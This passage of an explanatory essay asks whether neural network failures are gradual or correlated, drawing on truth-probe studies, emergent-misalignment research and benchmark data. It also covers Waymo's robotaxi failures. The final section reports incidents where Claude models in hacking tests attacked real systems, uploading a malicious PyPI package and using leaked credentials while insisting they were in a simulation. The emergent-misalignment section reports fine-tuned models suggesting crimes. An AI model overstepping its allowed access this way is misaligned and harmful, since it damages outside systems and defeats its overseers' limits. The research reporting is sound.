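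One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The most relevant feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Relevant features that stopped working were a bigger problem for the sparse probes than the irrelevant features the team had suspected of misleading them, since keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUC by just 0.02 on this task and 0.05 on another.

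The comparison between whole-vector and sparse probes mildly supports Loosemore. A probe on the whole vector can use signals that a few sparse features miss, and it held up better on unfamiliar data. Sparse probes also became more accurate on familiar data when they had more features. But the comparison doesn't show whether the extra signals fail independently.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

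Probes for truth have a mixed record on new material. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines some well-known ones for models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about Spanish-English translation in both models. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified just 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model.

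A classifier given only the wording, without a language model, got every "smaller than" statement wrong. It had presumably learned that a statement is true when the bigger number comes first, which is always wrong for "smaller than" statements. The smaller model's probe seems to have learned a similar rule.

Negation can have the same effect. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, while probes from the middle layers worked well. Perhaps the early layers represent only whether the city and country match, which would lead probes to rank false statements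 above true ones when the statements contain "not".

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind had an AUC above 0.95 on that kind and generally worked on the other four. But their AUC fell to about 0.55, little better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well on all of them. So one direction works across all these cases, but training on a single kind of truth does not find it.

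The general truth direction may not be the one the model uses. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer from one kind of data to another, using a measure that amounts to the correlation between two probes' scores on the new data. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, while the angle between the two probes' directions explained only 56 per cent. The angle was less predictive because the activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although the layer has 8,192. Two quite different directions can therefore give nearly the same readings, so counting directions would overstate how many independent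 signals the model has.

Other probes have transferred well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of them and on question answering. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), a probe predicted whether a small Qwen model was about to answer a question correctly. Trained only in English, it averaged an AUC of 0.729 across nine other languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each of those languages.

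### Losing a signal and reversing it

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found a more gradual failure. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, using Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell roughly in step as the model assigned lower probability to the new wording, though translation reduced it more than this pattern would predict. In their main comparison of models, probe performance declined fastest in the largest, which had 70 billion parameters.

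Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set of statements, so a low score means that truth had become harder to read from the activations, not just that an old probe no longer fitted. Negation did not lower the scores in this test. The model still separates true from false when a sentence contains "not", so the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues failed because their direction had changed meaning.

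Whether a signal fades or reverses matters because a reversed signal is still strong. A probe with an AUC of 0.07 separates true from false statements as well as one with 0.93, but with the labels swapped. When a signal fades, the scores for true and false statements move closer together, and a developer can treat scores near the middle as uncertain. A reversed probe keeps giving extreme scores, so that precaution would not catch its mistakes. A reversed feature also harms a decision more than a faded one, because it adds evidence for the wrong answer, as with the neurons that push the model toward "dog" instead of becoming inactive.

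A probe's average score can hide a reversal on some inputs. Suppose a probe is perfect on half of the new inputs and exactly reversed on the other half, with equally strong scores in both halves. Its overall AUC is 0.5, the same as for a probe that has learned nothing. The AUC of 0.55 for sycophantic lies could come from a weak signal or from a mixture of correct and reversed scores.

### Representations that reverse during a conversation

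A direction can also reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factual accuracy on Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model with 27 billion parameters. They gave it yes-or-no questions with either the right or the wrong answer filled in, and measured

margin = sum over all questions of (score with the right answer − score with the wrong answer)

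A positive margin means that the right answers look more factual to the probe, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, and the margin turned negative. The probe may simply have learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to its training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that stayed correct in both situations.

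Then they replayed two scripted conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic but hardly changed for general science questions. The share of questions the model answered correctly, shown in the table, followed a similar pattern.

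| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the representation changes with the role the model is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories changed the representation much less than conversations did. When the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, the margin partly recovered.

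If this explanation is right, the role is a shared cause that can change a model's answers on a whole topic at once. General facts were almost unaffected in both conversations, so the damage was limited. This gives some support to defenders of weak features, but a check on general knowledge would have missed the problem.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Steering that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions at the start made it less likely to do so after the chakra conversation. Nothing similar happened with the consciousness questions. The probes also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but showed little reliable change in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the smaller model makes less use of a long conversation. The study covers only a few conversations, and its main measurements were taken after the model answered, so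 they cannot show that the reversed direction caused the wrong answers.

### Emergent misalignment

A narrow change in training can alter a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they found malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

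*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment, although a reward contains far less information than a written example.

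Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare models before and after training. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the model with each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

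The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when bad answers made up only 5 per cent of the training data, but the test still found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The graders count an answer as misaligned only if it passes a fixed threshold, so a gradual change inside the model can look like a sudden change in its behaviour.

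### Evidence for a shared direction

Soligo and colleagues, whose results Wang and colleagues summarise, found a single direction by comparing a misaligned model's activations during its good and bad answers. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned. Removing it from several models that had become misaligned through different training made them behave better.

Nadaf looked for such directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The directions extracted for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

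Nadaf then blocked the shared directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad misalignment can be removed while the narrow behaviour remains.

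The evidence covers more than one family of models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models with single features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. Steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to their normal rates. They searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

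### One common cause or several

These experiments fit the idea of a common cause well. One internal change affects answers about money, politics and health, including subjects that the training didn't cover. The toxic persona feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) that ask the model to play a character. An unusual input could therefore trigger the same cause in a model whose weights are normal.

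However, most answers in the original experiment did not go wrong, and a group of related features may have caused the ones that did. Wang and colleagues found that different training data activated different mixtures of their ten features and led to different kinds of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors.

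Researchers also disagree about why the narrow lesson spreads. On what Nadaf calls the inference account, bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and training shifts the model towards that author on every subject. On the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. The persona directions that Nadaf found before training support the inference account. But Nadaf's fine-tuned models do not fit it well. They gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version, whereas the inference account implies that the insecure code should produce more.

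*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a third explanation, that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found similar levels after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced emergent misalignment in the Qwen model that Nadaf used, and at first about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it. The effect largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones, so the model had apparently been responding to length. Earlier work had linked misalignment to sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, but these changes did not consistently match the model's behaviour. These results weaken the case that misalignment is easy to reverse, including Wang and colleagues' finding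 that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it in GPT-4o. They have less bearing on the steering results, which Rao and colleagues did not test.

### Whether concepts are discrete features at all

All of this assumes that researchers can separate and count a model's concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that networks store human concepts in individual units, because the units that supposedly represent a concept often respond to it only weakly and do not function as that concept would. A network might instead spread a concept over all its parts, or learn only which outputs are probable for which inputs. Similarly, a chess program that searches through possible moves may regularly bring its knights out early without any part of it representing the rule "develop your knights".

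Sparse autoencoders don't settle whether concepts built from many weak features fail gradually or all at once, because the number of features depends partly on which autoencoder is used. Kantamneni and colleagues used versions with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features for the same model. A person would call "living room" one concept, but the autoencoder's feature for it worked in English and not in French. Researchers also usually assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text, and the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed cast doubt on that assumption.

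Loosemore's argument can hold despite this doubt, because he never required the elements of his systems to mean anything individually. But the doubt makes his claim of "extreme independence" harder to check, because researchers can't measure whether the elements fail separately if they can't identify them. Even without a list of features, they can still measure whether a model's judgements go wrong together.

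## What benchmarks show about the speed and overlap of failures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so researchers can use it to measure how often a model fails without identifying the features inside it. The best evidence for gradual failure comes from image benchmarks. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets. In over 100,000 evaluations, they compared each model's accuracy on pictures like its training data with its accuracy on pictures that differed from it.

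For each kind of shift, they plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its accuracy without it. The points usually lay close to a straight line, even though the models ranged from vision transformers to simple programs that copy the label of the most similar training picture. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy under the shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
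|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects | Different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
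| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models lost a predictable amount of accuracy under these shifts. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed that where accuracy follows a line, so does the rate at which pairs of models agree.

Models that are equally accurate on the original pictures tend to perform similarly on the shifted ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learned concepts fail unpredictably in new conditions. But each plot compares many models under one fixed shift, so it doesn't show whether a single model fails gradually as conditions get steadily worse.

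Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple mathematical model, in which the examples of two classes form two bell-shaped clouds. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the noise by γ, and tilts the line between the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, nearly every linear classifier then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

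where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on familiar data scores 94.8 per cent on shifted data, and one that is 90 per cent accurate scores 81.5 per cent.

The random tilt has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the directions the classifier uses. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the line can disappear, just as coordinated pushes defeated the 10,000 weak features. We would therefore expect straight lines from shifts that are unrelated to the features the models rely on.

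Some shifts produced no clear line. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of only 0.44, although it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across the picture in the same way as the photographs. The most worrying case is a tumour-detection task using tissue samples from breast cancer patients, with a shifted test set from a new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. A different stain changes the whole slide at once, much as cloud changed everything in the tank photographs.

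### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

The relation can also reverse, with models that are more accurate on familiar data doing worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can be enough to cause this if the data also contain many irrelevant features. Presumably a model has to use irrelevant features to learn the wrong labels, and it then makes errors when those features change.

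Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that reversals look rare, despite the harm shortcuts do in new conditions, because many popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make a spurious feature harmful. For example, testing whether a model relies on grass to recognise cows requires photographs of cows without grass, not just new photographs of cows in fields. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers in the field tend to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

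The harmful cases can also be present but outnumbered. Suppose a shifted test set has 90 pictures with familiar backgrounds and 10 with misleading ones. A model that relies heavily on backgrounds gets 85 of the 90 right but only 1 of the 10, for a total of 86. A model that relies on them less gets 78 of the 90 and 6 of the 10, for a total of 84. The first model scores higher overall even though it does much worse on the pictures with misleading backgrounds.

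Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of pictures like these 10, and found groups in which the line does not hold. The pictures in these groups had meaningful properties in common, which luck would not explain, although any search for exceptions will find some by luck.

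So the straight lines are good evidence about the shifts in the benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about how often a common cause disturbs many features at once, because the benchmarks may have left out many such cases.

### How a smooth average hides sudden failures

Every point on those plots is an average over thousands of pictures. Suppose two classifiers label photographs as they are darkened on a scale from 0 to 100. The first is always right about a photograph up to some level of darkness and always wrong beyond it. This breaking point varies between photographs, following a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The second classifier has the same chance of being right about every photograph at a given level. That chance falls smoothly as the photographs darken, and it always equals the share of photographs the first classifier gets right.

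Now test each photograph four times at each level, changing the framing slightly each time.

| Darkness | Average accuracy of either classifier | Right all four times, with breaking points | Right all four times, without breaking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| 35 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.1% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| 65 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.06% |

The classifiers have the same average accuracy at each level of darkness. When the darkness increases from 49 to 51, the classifier with breaking points goes from always right to always wrong on a photograph whose breaking point is 50, while its average accuracy falls by only about 5 points.

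To tell gradual failure from sudden failure, researchers need separate results for each input at many levels of change, with several tries at each level. They also need to record how wrong each answer is, because a count of right answers doesn't show this.

Few studies publish data this detailed, but some come close. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored individual pictures by how confusing they were to a network. Shifted test sets contained more confusing pictures, which was a major source of the drop in accuracy. This fits better with more pictures moving into a hard group than with every picture getting slightly harder. The study also distinguishes backgrounds that suggest one particular wrong class, as the sea suggests a ship, from details that weakly suggest several. Combining networks helped with pictures whose misleading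 details suggested several classes, which may partly explain why averaging CLIP models worked.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 language models on the same questions in different wordings. The table gives the figures for the median model on two sets of mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
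|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |

For about a fifth of the GSM8K questions, whether the answer was right therefore depended on the wording. Of the questions the median model got wrong in their original wording, it got 64 per cent right in at least one other wording. It also failed at least one rewording of 18 per cent of the questions it had originally got right. These abrupt changes on single questions are not visible in an average of 93.8 per cent. They are not breaking points in the sense of the example, though, because the wordings have no natural order from mild to severe.

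### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, tests for this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100 per cent on a lenient measure that allows several tries. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all four variants, the five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The gap between the lenient and strict measures was 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least.

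The strict score also helps show whether a model's mistakes are independent. Suppose that passing a group requires sixteen right answers, four on each of four variants. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would pass only about 61 per cent of the groups if its mistakes were independent, and 97 per cent if it always got a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The actual average is about 86 per cent, so a model that makes one mistake in a group is considerably more likely to make another there. Its mistakes are partly random and partly due to something the variants share.

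Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The main types, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Pictures accompany 58 per cent of the questions, so visual errors are somewhat over-represented. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

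The benchmark overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues based a group on a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. This selection doesn't explain why models sometimes fail questions they can answer.

Visual tests can also be much harder than this for models and still be easy for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), people got 96.1 per cent of 85 questions right, on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got nine right (10.6 per cent) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task. The questions that the six models got right overlapped only weakly, but this is normal with so few successes and doesn't show that the models fail independently. Two models with nine right answers each would share only about one by chance.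 For most of the questions, no model got the right answer.

### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measured the share of models that picked the most popular wrong answer on 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The chance level in each row of the table is the result expected if models chose at random among the wrong options.

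| Study | Models | Agreement on wrong answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% on average | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% on average | 12.7% |
| *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* | 37 | From 22.6% to 100%, depending on the question | 22.6% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracted about three quarters of all wrong answers, the models' wrong answers would agree 60 per cent of the time even if the models had nothing else in common. But a tempting option is itself a common cause of failure, like the difficult inputs that made Knight and Leveson's programs fail together.

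More accurate models also agree more often when they are wrong. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Their statistical model predicts about 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models from the same company agreed slightly more than others, but accuracy mattered more.

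Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply by both being right. Their score is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 is the chance level and 1 is complete agreement. For questions with k options, chance agreement is

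p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If both are 0.7 and there are ten options, chance agreement is 0.5, so an observed agreement of 0.65 gives a score of 0.3.

They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The score rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different type of network did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

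Errors in the answer key could explain some of this. If the official answer is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the true one and all be marked wrong. More accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so answer-key errors would make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Shared errors can also lead every firm to reject the same job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would place low.

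In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even without shared errors, but probably not this much. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 95 per cent of the time.

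### From shared errors between models to features inside one

None of these studies measures features inside a model, and errors that models share are only indirect evidence about errors that features share. Suppose two models both decide by a majority vote of the same eleven features, and each feature points to the wrong answer on 30 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Both models are then wrong on the same 7.8 per cent of inputs, even though the features fail independently.

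Conversely, if one model recognises animals only by features of the background and another only by features of the fur, all the features inside each model may fail together. But if backgrounds and fur mislead on different pictures, the two models will never be wrong on the same picture.

Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes are a rough guide to mechanisms. If that is right, the growing overlap in mistakes suggests that capable models are learning similar features. One model would then be less likely to catch another's mistakes, but the overlap doesn't show whether the features inside either model fail one at a time or together.

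## Failures of systems in use

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

The team found that a network could identify the institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the others, so ranking the pictures by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. That ranking can't separate the Indiana X-rays, because they all come from the same place. The network must have learned something about pneumonia as well, or its AUC there would have dropped to 0.5.

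The accuracy figures are reliable because they come from a researchers' test, not an accident with patients. But they are averages, so they don't show whether the network became slightly less sure about every X-ray or badly wrong about a few. The loss of accuracy also varies between systems, as it did among the tumour detectors that Miller and colleagues tested at a new hospital.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

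On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo (2026) later told the state's utilities regulator that some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. Around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

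Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a harsher account, reporting that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it has probably counted stops as cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

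Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right. It is sensible for a car to ask for help at a confusing intersection, and on most days it would have got a prompt answer, but the cars failed together because they were all waiting in the same queue.

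Queues are a good example of how a gradual change can produce a sudden failure. Suppose that remote workers can answer ten requests a minute and that requests arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time until an answer, in minutes, is

1 / (10 − requests per minute)

The wait is 12 seconds at five requests a minute, one minute at nine, and ten minutes at 9.9. Above ten, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Nobody outside Waymo can work out what its limit was, because the company declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

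According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, and such a jam may be hard to clear with a system that treats each car as independent. This feedback resembles that in the overloaded Hopfield network, where every flipped unit made further flips more likely.

Cars across the fleet had been reporting dark traffic lights all afternoon, which gave plenty of warning of a problem that no single car could have predicted. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from cars, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Marking a region should shorten the queue, but it also gives every car there the same new information, so if somebody marks the wrong region, all the cars in it will be misinformed together.

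### The same mistake in seven cars

Waymo's trouble with roadworks in 2026 was different because the cars' own software made the wrong decisions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the events. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

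The seven cars ran the same software, with the same features and weights, so an arrangement of cones that misleads one of them will probably mislead the next. If seven human drivers had all done this on one day, we would have more reason to suspect the cones. Knight and Leveson's students at least wrote their programs separately. Waymo judged that all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel had the defect.

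The filing says that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These two reasons have different implications for the weak-feature argument. If the cars did not recognise the zone, the signs, cones and other cues failed together as evidence. If they recognised it but gave priority to avoiding something else, the cues may have been adequate but overridden by one strong consideration. The filing does not specify which explanation applies to which car.

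All the vehicles had updated software by 29 June, but the problem continued. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after they repeatedly entered work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. This was a reasonable precaution, because a mistake by one copy of the software is evidence about all the other copies.

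### Told that the internet was not there

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a secret. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

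In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, so that its practice target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

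During the run, the model received a great deal of evidence that it was not in a simulation. Anthropic showed each output the model had received from the systems it was using, without the surrounding transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be from real systems, so a majority vote would have favoured "real". During the incident, the model clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the output was real.

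The individual cues were good and the model could read them, but its readings were not independent. Once it had concluded that it was in a simulation, it interpreted the next cue to fit that conclusion. When PyPI's defences against bots "smelled" real, the model raised the possibility that this was the real site, but one action later it was again fairly confident that it was not.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model admitted in about 88 per cent of its answers that it might. The figure was still around 60 per cent at action 170, then fell to about 15 per cent by action 250. Most of the decline therefore took place within about 80 of the run's nearly 1,900 actions, long before the package was published.

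### Whether one statement outweighed the cues

The other incidents weaken the case that a single strong statement, the one about having no internet access, outweighed hundreds of weak cues. All four models had the same statement in their instructions, but only Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model came to describe the internet as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real company's website, and attacked it anyway because the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic does not report any runs without the statement, which would test this explanation directly.

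Later statements could outweigh weak cues. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from just before it decided to upload. When they added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificates, it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. When they added one line saying that the host was live on the public internet, it never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22 per cent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

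Opus 4.7 reacted similarly to a different kind of statement. It engaged with the real website in 69 per cent of replays, and in 67 per cent when the researchers added a registration record showing a business several years old. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

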